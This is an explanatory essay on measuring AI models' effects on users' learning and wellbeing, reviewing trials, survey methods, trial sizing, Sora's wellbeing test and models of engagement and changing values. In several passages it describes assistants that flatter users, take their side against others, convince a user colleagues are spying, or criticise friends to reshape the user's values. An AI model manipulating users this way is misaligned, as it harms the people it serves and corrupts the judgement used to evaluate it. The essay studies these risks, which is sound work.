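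PsyPost reports that GPT Base sometimes made mistakes, which students copied without understanding the material. A more accurate model would raise practice scores further without giving students any more reason to think for themselves. Asking the students wouldn't have revealed the problem, since PsyPost reports a significant mismatch between how much they thought they had learned and how they performed.

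The trial was short and used GPT-4, which is now old, but more recent evidence points the same way. Fortune (2026) describes research from Stockholm University and the University of Hong Kong in which monthly exam scores fell by 20 per cent within six months. The fall came mainly from students who used AI to complete their homework quickly and accurately. These students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between them and their classmates may explain part of the fall, but the research followed them for much longer than a single exam.

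This problem arises only for some tasks. An accountant who needs one formula for today's budget may lose nothing by never learning to write it. A student may send the assistant the same request, but the student's finished worksheet matters mainly as a means of learning. A developer could ask users whether they want to learn or just need the answer, but a student who wants to finish homework quickly has a reason to choose the answer.

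## Can an assistant's effect on a person's wellbeing be measured?

A student can finish every worksheet with an assistant's help and still end up worse off, which is one reason to judge assistants by users' wellbeing over weeks or longer. Psychologists have measured wellbeing with questionnaires for decades. Measuring an assistant's effect on wellbeing is harder, because a developer has to know how the same people would have felt without the assistant, or with a different version of it.

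### What the questionnaires ask

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". People rate them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The PERMA Profiler covers more of life: positive emotion, engagement (absorption in what one is doing, rather than use of a product), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. People answer questions such as "In general, how often do you feel joyful?" on a scale from 0 to 10.

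Researchers can measure loneliness with dedicated scales. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) used the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which people rate statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone" from 0 ("I never feel this way") to 3 ("I often feel this way").

Long surveys put people off, so researchers often shorten them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used six statements from a longer inventory. The statements covered life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support from others and belonging.

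A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, measures how closely the answers to different items agree, with 1 as the maximum. The Satisfaction with Life Scale had an alpha of 0.87 in its original study, and people's scores two months apart correlated at 0.82. The six statements that Zhang and colleagues used had an alpha of 0.88, as we'd expect if the answers to any two statements correlated at about 0.55.

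A reliability of 0.88 is good enough to compare groups but not to follow one person. It means the random error in a score is about 0.35 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread between people. A change between two surveys contains the error of both, which comes to about 0.49 standard deviations. One person's score would have to move by almost a whole standard deviation before we could be fairly sure that their wellbeing had changed. In an average over thousands of people, most of this error cancels out.

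A high alpha also doesn't show that a questionnaire covers the right things. Answers to six questions about mood would correlate strongly with each other but could still fail to show that someone had stopped seeing their friends.

### Heavy users are different before they start

The easiest study to run is a survey that compares how heavy and light chatbot users feel. But people who seek out companion chatbots often give loneliness and unmet social needs as reasons, according to Guingrich and Graziano's earlier research. If lonely people use chatbots more, heavy users will have lower wellbeing even if chatbots have no effect on them.

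Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and no effect on any of them. Two hundred are lonely and have an average wellbeing of 4 out of 7, while the other 800 average 5. Forty per cent of the lonely users become heavy users, compared with 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Lonely users | Other users | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 80 | 80 | 4.50 |
| Light users | 120 | 720 | 4.86 |

Heavy users score 0.36 points lower, but this gap alone doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them. The chatbot may even have helped, if the lonely users would have felt worse without it.

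Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start of a study, but not for things they didn't measure or things that happened later. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, and a survey from before the break-up can't account for that.

Random assignment solves this problem because chance decides who gets which chatbot, but it works only for what the researchers assign. If they assign people to a version of ChatGPT and let them decide how long to use it, comparing heavy and light users within the trial is as weak as it would be in a survey.

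### OpenAI's studies with MIT

The best-known trial, which the New York Times investigation described, has this limitation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), some from OpenAI and the rest from the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. They assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

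In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effects. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

The findings seemed more striking when the researchers first announced them. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reported that brief use of voice was associated with better wellbeing and long daily use with worse. It also linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence. A trial with nine combinations and four outcomes allows many comparisons, so a few are likely to look interesting by chance.

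Guingrich and Graziano point out in their review of earlier work that everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. So the trial, whatever its size, couldn't have shown whether using a chatbot left people better or worse off than not using one.

OpenAI ran a parallel analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, using automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional engagement, such as affection or requests for support. The vast majority of conversations had none. OpenAI also looked at the heaviest users of voice mode, defined as the 1,000 people who sent the most messages on a given day. Even among them, emotional conversations made up a large share of use for only a small group. People in that small group were more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend".

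The analysis of 40 million interactions is better evidence than the trial about how people use ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about how ChatGPT affects their wellbeing. OpenAI assigned nothing at random, and a classifier detects what people write in their conversations rather than how their lives are going. OpenAI also surveyed some users about their feelings towards ChatGPT, but it could only correlate their answers with their conversations.

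### Does personal advice help?

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomised both the chatbot's behaviour and the subject of the conversation. A representative UK sample of 2,302 people each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers created eight versions of this conversation by varying whether the chatbot had safety instructions, suggested specific actions and knew personal details about the participant. A control group talked about hobbies.

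Immediately after the conversation, participants who had discussed a problem had lower wellbeing than the control group, perhaps because thinking about a problem for 20 minutes is unpleasant. About 95 per cent of participants answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent reported having followed the chatbot's advice. By then, the two groups' wellbeing no longer differed. However, participants whose chatbot knew their personal details reported higher wellbeing than those whose chatbot didn't.

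The trial found that advice from a chatbot was no better for wellbeing than chatting with one about hobbies, which is what the control group did. It didn't test whether either was better than no conversation. What people report about themselves should also be treated with caution, because 59.5 per cent of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's advice too.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

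One conversation may be too little to change anyone's wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished.

The researchers varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. They took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the user. Adding this direction makes the model friendlier, and subtracting it makes the model more formal. Each participant talked to one of five versions, from very formal to very friendly. The researchers also assigned participants to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics.

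Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and contact with other people. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The table shows the difference between people who used friendly versions and people who used formal ones.

| Outcome | Friendly versions compared with formal versions |
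|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points out of 100 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The friendly versions made people feel slightly better in the moment and more attached, but had no detectable effect on their wellbeing after a month. This null result is much more informative than most because the interval for emotional health is narrow enough to largely rule out an average effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

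The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. This gap may reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing emotions. In a second study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had a single conversation and then waited a month. Compared with them, people who talked about their feelings every day were no worse off, while people who talked about politics were somewhat better off. The researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random, so this comparison is only suggestive.

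The trial also shows why a developer shouldn't judge a friendly personality by users' first impressions. In the first session, participants found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points.

### Comparisons with people who had no chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. People who attributed more human qualities to Replika reported that it affected their relationships more, but they were not assigned to see it that way, so those perceptions may not have caused the difference.

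The most positive result comes from an app designed to improve wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Flourish, an app in which a chatbot talks to users about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. In autumn 2024, the researchers gave the app to about half of 486 students at three American colleges and put the others on a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations, and did better on loneliness, belonging and resilience. There was no significant change in depression, anxiety or stress.

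There are several reasons to discount this evidence somewhat. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and another advises it and owns shares. Students knew whether they had the app, and those who had it may have felt better because they expected to. The researchers also tested many outcomes, and most of the results for change over time were only just significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Even if the benefits are real, they may come from the activities that Flourish recommends, which a general assistant may rarely suggest.

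The trial still illustrates why a control group matters. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, presumably because students made friends, so a company that surveyed only its own users before and after would have credited the app with the whole decrease. Flourishing, a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships, stayed level among students with the app but fell slightly among the others, so the same company would have concluded that the app had no effect on it.

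### A year with AI companions

Few trials last longer than a month or two, and some harms could take longer to appear. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. They conclude in their subtitle that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction".

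The detailed results take some care to reconcile with that claim. The table covers the 331 people who were still using chatbots at the second survey. It shows how strongly each kind of engagement was related to their wellbeing at that point, after adjusting for their wellbeing a year earlier. A figure of −0.10 would mean that people one standard deviation higher in engagement were 0.10 standard deviations lower in wellbeing.

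| Kind of engagement | Engagement a year earlier | Engagement at the second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Companionship, from a survey question | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Companionship, from users' own descriptions | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Confiding in chatbots | 0.01 | −0.12 |

None of the estimates for earlier engagement differs significantly from zero. The negative relationship is with engagement at the second survey, when people also reported their wellbeing, and it is significant for every measure except the survey question on companionship.

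The subtitle is compatible with these figures because it says "sustained". Each estimate for earlier engagement compares people who use chatbots equally now but differed a year ago. If chatbots lower wellbeing mainly through recent use, this comparison removes most of the effect, so we'd expect a figure near zero. People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and Zhang and colleagues count the indirect effect of early use through later use as part of the effect. With the direct and indirect effects combined, people one standard deviation higher in engagement at the start were about 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations lower in wellbeing a year later.

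But the figures fit another explanation equally well. People whose lives got worse during the year may have turned to chatbots for comfort, which would also link current use to current wellbeing. Two surveys can't separate these explanations. The finding about human contact can't either, because only the second survey measured how much time people spent with others in person. Heavy users of chatbots saw other people less, but we don't know whether they had seen people more a year earlier.

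Zhang and colleagues also tested replacing engagement at the second survey with a simulated figure for some point during the year. The relationship stayed negative but weakened as the simulated figure moved closer to engagement at the start. The study is therefore weak evidence that companion chatbots lower wellbeing, though it is a good reason to run a longer trial.

### How many people would a trial need?

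Most of these trials found no effect on general wellbeing, but a small trial can easily miss a small effect. The rule of thumb for sizing a trial of break reminders has a counterpart for questionnaire scores. If d is the effect in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group for the same 80 per cent chance of detecting it is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Detecting an effect of 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, takes about 392 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.04, the size of Kirk and colleagues' estimate for social health, takes about 9,800.

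An effect of 0.04 standard deviations is tiny for any one person, but it could still matter for a product with a billion users. On the life-satisfaction question that Zhang and colleagues used, it is about 0.07 points out of 7, equivalent to one person in 15 moving up or down by one point.

Asking people about their wellbeing before the trial makes it much more efficient. Most of the differences between people at the end already existed at the start, and researchers can subtract them. If scores before and after have a correlation of r, the number needed falls to 1 − r² of the original. In the Character.AI study, earlier wellbeing predicted later wellbeing with a coefficient of about 0.74. This comes from a regression with other variables, so it isn't exactly a correlation, but as an approximation it gives

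9,800 × (1 − 0.74²) ≈ 4,400

people in each group. A year is a long gap, and over a month the correlation would probably be higher and the number lower.

The table applies the same calculation to the trials, assuming that they divided people evenly between their conditions.

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | With a baseline score (r = 0.74) |
|---|---|---|---|
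| One of the nine combinations against another (Fang and colleagues) | 109 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| One of the three modes, such as text, against another (Fang and colleagues) | 327 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Replika against word games (Guingrich and Graziano) | 92 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Flourish against a waiting list (Cachia and colleagues) | 243 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Advice against hobbies (Luettgau and colleagues) | 2,046 and 256 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

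None of these trials could reliably detect an effect of 0.04. Fang and colleagues found no significant differences, which makes large effects of voice or subject less likely, but a company couldn't take this result as evidence that its product is safe.

A large platform could run a much better trial. Suppose that 5 per cent of invited users agree to take part, and that only 37 per cent of those answer the second survey, as in the Character.AI study. To end up with 4,400 people in each of two groups, a company would have to invite about 475,000 users, which is less than 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. Companies already run A/B tests on new models, so they would only have to add two short surveys and wait several weeks.

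Before releasing a new version, the company should ask whether it can rule out harm, which is a stricter test than failing to find any. With 4,400 people in each group and a baseline score, the 95 per cent interval would extend about 0.03 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If the estimate showed no difference between the new version and the old one, the company could be fairly confident that the new version wasn't lowering average wellbeing by more than that.

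Such a trial would compare two versions of an assistant, which is the comparison a developer needs when deciding on a release. It wouldn't show whether people are better off with the assistant than without it. To test that, researchers would have to get some regular users to stop using it for a month, and people who agree to stop may not be typical.

Measures of general wellbeing may also be too broad to detect the effect of a particular change. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice affected people's satisfaction with their social lives. A developer who suspects that a new version takes users' side in quarrels could learn more by asking users how they are getting on with friends and family than by asking about their lives as a whole.

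### Harm to a small group

An average can stay the same while a few people get much worse. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab acknowledge that platform-wide figures may not show the effects of emotional use because so few people use ChatGPT this way.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. If a new version lowered these users' wellbeing by half a standard deviation, a serious harm, and didn't affect anyone else, the overall average would fall by 0.00075 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 28 million people in each group, or nearly 13 million if their wellbeing was also measured before the trial. The trial of 8,800 people would include about 13 of those affected.

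Recruiting people from the vulnerable group would make the problem manageable, because detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes only 63 people per version. The company would have to identify vulnerable people before assigning versions, since a version that makes people more attached would otherwise change who counts as vulnerable.

Kirk and colleagues found that some participants came to like their chatbot less over the month while growing sadder about the conversations ending, a pattern the researchers regard as a possible early sign of dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a friendly version instead of a formal one, even though the two groups had the same average emotional health. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, and nobody knows how many of these people would go on to have problems.

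### Dropout, self-report and adaptation

People who leave a study can distort its result. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 63 per cent of participants didn't return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the website where they were recruited. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were less likely to return, and so were people with higher wellbeing. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned. Part of that drop reflects who left, because those who returned tended to be less happy to begin with. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured, but unmeasured differences could still affect the result.

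Dropout biases a trial more if the versions being compared cause it. Suppose that 1,000 people in each group have an average wellbeing of 5 out of 7, and that the new version drives away 100 of the unhappiest, who average 3. The remaining 900 average 5.2, so the new version appears to have improved wellbeing. A company should therefore survey everyone it assigned, including those who have stopped using the product, and contact them by email instead of through the app. Paying participants also helps. The paid trials by Luettgau and Kirk that followed people for weeks kept at least about nine in ten participants.

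Self-report causes fewer problems in a randomised trial than in a survey. Some people always give cheerful answers, but randomisation puts similar numbers of them in each group. The assistant can still change how people answer. Someone who has spent a month with a chatbot that praises their progress may rate their life more highly without living any better. Expectations could differ between groups in the Flourish trial, but they shouldn't differ much when two versions of a model are compared, because users usually don't know which version they have.

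Researchers can also compare survey answers with choices that take people time or effort. At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44 per cent did. Those participants had also reported more sadness about the conversations ending, which suggests that the survey answers reflected real feelings. To measure wellbeing itself, a company could ask about concrete facts, such as how many evenings a user spent with other people last week.

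People also get used to changes in their lives, which can mislead researchers in two ways. The lift in mood from Kirk and colleagues' friendly versions shrank over the month, so a trial that stopped after a few days would have overstated it. But someone who gradually loses touch with friends may adapt and report being as satisfied as before. A survey taken after the novelty of a new chatbot has worn off may therefore miss this loss, which is another reason to ask about evenings with other people.

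The models studied in a long trial also go out of date. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B are now old, and Character.AI may have changed its chatbots during the year between Zhang and colleagues' surveys. Developers would have to keep each version available for as long as they wanted to study it, or accept that they were measuring the effect of a series of updates.

### Does measuring wellbeing invade people's privacy?

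Many people would object to an AI company asking whether they are lonely. The company may already hold their private conversations, and a wellbeing score linked to them would be sensitive. A future owner of the company could use the score to sell things to unhappy people, and a data breach could expose it. Users who know the company is monitoring their mood may also stop confiding in the assistant, including those who have no one else to tell.

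This objection is strong against scoring the wellbeing of every user, but much weaker against a trial, which can be voluntary and collect very little data. Because people are assigned a version at random, researchers can work out the effect without reading any conversations. They need only each person's version and their scores before and afterwards. An outside research group could hold the answers, send the company only the averages, and delete the link to users' accounts after the second survey.

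Existing studies do some of this. Zhang and colleagues recontacted only people who had agreed to it, and collected no identifying information. In the analysis of 40 million interactions, OpenAI's system kept the classifiers' labels but not the conversations, which no employee read. But OpenAI's approach still processes the conversations of people who never volunteered, which a voluntary survey doesn't need to do.

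Asking permission limits the study to volunteers, who differ from other users. People in crisis, whom a company should worry about most, may be especially unlikely to answer a survey. The comparison between versions would still be fair, but only for the kind of people who volunteer. A company could check how typical volunteers are by comparing their ages and amount of use with those of other users. Researchers would also need a plan for participants whose answers suggest they are in danger, which would be hard to carry out if the survey were completely anonymous.

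### A model version or a single conversation?

A trial with enough people can measure the average effect of a model version on its users. It can also measure the average effect of a kind of conversation if that effect is large. For example, Luettgau and colleagues found that discussing a problem temporarily lowered wellbeing.

Measuring a typical conversation's contribution to someone's life is far harder. Suppose a new version raises wellbeing by 0.04 standard deviations over a month in which each user has 100 conversations, and each conversation contributes equally. One conversation adds 0.0004 standard deviations. A company that changed only one conversation per person would need about 98 million people in each group to detect this effect, or 44 million if it also measured everyone's wellbeing beforehand.

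Even that would give only an average over everyone's conversations. For one user on one evening, we can't observe how the same person would have fared after a different conversation, and the error in a single questionnaire score is hundreds of times larger than the effect. A person reading the transcript can sometimes make a reasonable guess, for example if the assistant urged someone to stop taking their medication and they did, but most conversations contain no such evidence. This is a serious obstacle to using wellbeing as a reward, because training has to score individual replies.

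## Can users' judgement on reflection be the standard?

Researchers can't isolate what a single conversation did to someone's life, but the person who had it may have a view. They know what they wanted, whether they followed the advice and how things went afterwards. Reflective endorsement, the user's own judgement looking back, draws on that knowledge. A student who was glad to finish a worksheet in five minutes might decide after the exam that hints would have been better, and this standard counts the later opinion.

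Reflective endorsement lets users decide what matters in their own lives. Everyone answers the same questions on a wellbeing questionnaire, so someone who gives up evenings with friends to write a novel may score lower even if they don't regret it.

### What does "on reflection" mean?

"Users' judgement on reflection" can refer to three different judgements. For example, a user might ask an assistant whether to leave their job, get an encouraging answer and resign.

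| Verdict | What the user judges by | What it can correct | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a delay | Much the same facts, a month later | The excitement or relief of the moment | Mistakes the user hasn't discovered |
| After seeing the consequences | How life has gone since they resigned | Advice that sounded good and turned out badly | Luck, and how things would have gone if they had stayed |
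| The verdict an informed person would give | Everything relevant, including what the user never learns | Undiscovered mistakes | Nobody can observe it, so someone has to estimate it |

Even after a delay, users don't always learn the consequences. As the rated conversations with Claude suggested, if an assistant convinces someone that colleagues are spying on them, that person may never find out that it isn't true.

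Users can judge good advice too harshly on reflection. An assistant might accurately describe the risks of resigning, and the user might resign, be unlucky and then rate the advice poorly. Luck averages out over thousands of users, but it makes one person's verdict a noisy guide to the quality of one answer.

Anthropic uses the third version in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on Claude for some things if, on reflection, they would endorse doing so. So the same request for code may call for different help depending on whether the person wants to learn programming.

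The word "would" means that Claude has to estimate the user's considered view during the conversation, before the user has formed one. The wording therefore guides Claude's conduct but doesn't by itself give Anthropic anything to measure. Anthropic could check the estimates by asking a sample of users some weeks later whether they were glad to have relied on Claude, but their answers would be the first or second verdict, with the same gaps.

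### Altman's test for Sora

OpenAI has made a commitment based on a judgement that users can give. It concerned Sora, an app for making short AI videos and scrolling through other people's, which the company launched on 30 September 2025 with *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025). In *Sora 2*, a post on his own blog, Altman wrote that most users, "looking back on the past 6 months, should feel that their life is better" than it would have been without the app. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would discontinue the service. He also mentioned periodic checks on how Sora affected users' mood and wellbeing.

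Unlike OpenAI's August 2025 statement about ChatGPT, this test has a period, a threshold and a consequence. But Altman didn't specify whom OpenAI would ask, which could decide the result. Suppose 1,000 people try the app and 300 still use it six months later. If 70 per cent of those 300 and 20 per cent of the 700 who left feel better off for it, the app passes easily among current users but fails among everyone who tried it, of whom only 35 per cent feel better off.

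A majority rule also ignores how much better or worse people feel. An app could pass if 51 per cent of its users were slightly pleased they had used it and the other 49 per cent bitterly regretted it.

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, six days before the app had been out for six months, so no member of the public had yet used it for the full period. The company gave no public reason, but MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Altman told employees it would free up resources for new models. Other accounts also point to business reasons:

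- The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026), described a refocus on business and coding products before a possible stock market listing.
- Sora's heavy computing demands had left other research teams with less capacity, according to a Reuters source relayed by Jacobs (2026), in *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*.
- New downloads fell by 32 per cent in December 2025 from the month before, according to Appfigures data in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026).

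None of these accounts mentions what users thought looking back, and OpenAI appears not to have published any result, so the closure isn't evidence that Sora failed the test or that OpenAI ever ran it. The app went offline on 26 April, and TechInformed (2026) gives 24 September as the end date for developers' access to the model. In October, PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was discussing access to Sora with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. Such a deal wouldn't necessarily bring back the app that Altman's test was about.

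The test is also missing from OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (3 February 2026), which sets out the principles behind the feed. OpenAI said it might rank videos using signals that included views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of something. Ranking videos by one set of signals and judging the whole app by another is consistent, provided that the company does both.

### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

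A company may need to ask users what they want, even when it can see how much they use its product. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to show how usage can mislead even a company that wants only to benefit its users. They compare such a company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

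In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and looks at items such as posts or videos one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. While interested, the deliberate self gets an average value v from each item, and it remains interested after each one with probability q. For every item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.

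On average, the deliberate self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that, the user is stuck until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. So for a user who opens the app:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8, the deliberate self wants five items and gains 5 from them. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content more compelling but no better.

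| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |

Sessions double in length while their value falls to zero. If p rises any further, a visit does the user more harm than good, and the deliberate self, which can foresee this, stops opening the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily until the user abruptly quit.

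Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If p stays at 0 and the content holds the deliberate self's interest for longer, with q at 0.875, the user again views eight items but gains 8 from them instead of 2. Session length is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell them apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay and comparing that with how long they stayed. For example, with p at 0.75, a user who wants five items views eight, and the three unwanted items indicate how compelling the content is. But they warn against simply minimising regretted use, because a platform that people never open would produce no regret, and some content is both harder to put down and more enjoyable.

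The model also suggests another interpretation of break reminders. A break gives the deliberate self a chance to leave, so if many people leave, the content was probably keeping them there against their better judgement. A large effect from ChatGPT's reminders would therefore be partly a bad sign about the sessions they interrupt.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones, and their model can't show that this is right. For example, someone may feel guilty about an evening of silly conversations with a chatbot even though the break did them good. The model also fits a feed better than an assistant, since a chatbot conversation continues only when the user writes another message.

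### Ranking tweets by what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered, among other questions, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

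In Twitter's own experiments, engagement ranking had made people spend more time on the site. But participants preferred the tweets it chose to the most recent ones by only 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets chosen by engagement ranking also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24).

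Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with the engagement timeline, this one had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

But the third timeline was less partisan and hostile almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The third timeline also did not differ significantly from the engagement timeline in how its tweets made people feel about either side. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore leave people hearing less from those they disagree with. Similarly, an assistant that follows users' stated wishes might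 become calmer and less flattering in general but still take the user's side against an absent flatmate.

This may not happen on every subject or with every design. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own racial or religious group, the opposite of what they found for politics. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, and a larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from opponents. Using hostility to break ties between equally popular tweets made the timeline much less hostile without showing people more from their own side, but it did so by adding a goal that the participants' preferences didn't include.

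The study is also only partly a test of reflection. Participants' answers were more deliberate than clicks, but they gave them right after reading each tweet, and nobody used the third timeline long enough to look back on it.

### An assistant can change the judgement

A longer wait creates a different problem, because people's values change and an assistant they talk to every day can help to change them. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's values as fixed. The main objection to reflective endorsement is that the assistant may shape the judgement users later use to evaluate it.

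In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues express this problem mathematically. In the standard model of an AI system that makes decisions, a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step according to the situation s, the system's action a and the resulting situation s′. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's current values, to get R_θ(s, a, s′). Because the same step can score differently under the person's earlier and later values, and the system's actions can affect the later values, somebody has to decide which set of values counts.

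An invented example shows why this is hard. Two users each change how they spend their evenings because of an assistant. The table shows how much an evening is worth by each user's earlier values and by their later ones.

| What changed | Earlier values: old habit, new habit | Later values: old habit, new habit |
|---|---|---|
| From seeing friends to talking to the assistant, after it kept criticising the friends | 5, 2 | 1, 6 |
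| From watching television to playing the piano, after it encouraged lessons | 5, 2 | 1, 6 |

Both users are better off by their later values and worse off by their earlier ones. Requiring an improvement by both sets of values would protect the first user's friendships, but it would also stop the second from coming to love the piano. Most of us would want to treat these two cases differently, but no rule based only on the scores can do so, because the scores are identical.

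Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and reach a similar conclusion, that each may allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. They also show that existing training methods may systematically encourage questionable influence when people's values can change. A user's verdict after six months has the same weakness, because an assistant can earn a good one by lowering the user's opinion of the rest of their life, without improving it.

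Some evidence suggests that chatbots can change what people want without helping them. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier chatbots made people keener on AI companionship without improving their emotional health. The average shift was small, and nobody was trying to produce it. Training that rewarded users' later judgements could cause a larger shift.

Users' later judgement still has some value even if the assistant helped to shape it. Teachers and friends change our values too, and we don't dismiss a graduate's gratitude because the university helped to form it. To judge such a change, we ask whether the teacher told the truth, whether the student wanted to change and whether they were free to hear other opinions. A developer could ask similar questions about an assistant. It could invite users to write down their goals at the start and show them these goals when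 it later asks them to judge the assistant. If a user who wanted to see more of their friends now sees them less and is happy about it, the assistant may have manipulated them, or their goals may have changed for good reasons. The developer would have reason to check what the assistant told the user.

### The life that didn't happen

Even users whose values haven't changed can't fully make the comparison that Altman's test requires, because they see only the outcome of the choice they made. The person who resigned knows how the new job is going, but not whether the old one would have led to a promotion or a breakdown. People struggle with such comparisons even on single tasks, as the programmers in METR's first trial did when they judged whether AI had saved them time.

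Users may also credit a product with changes that would have happened anyway, such as the fall in loneliness that both groups in the Flourish trial reported.

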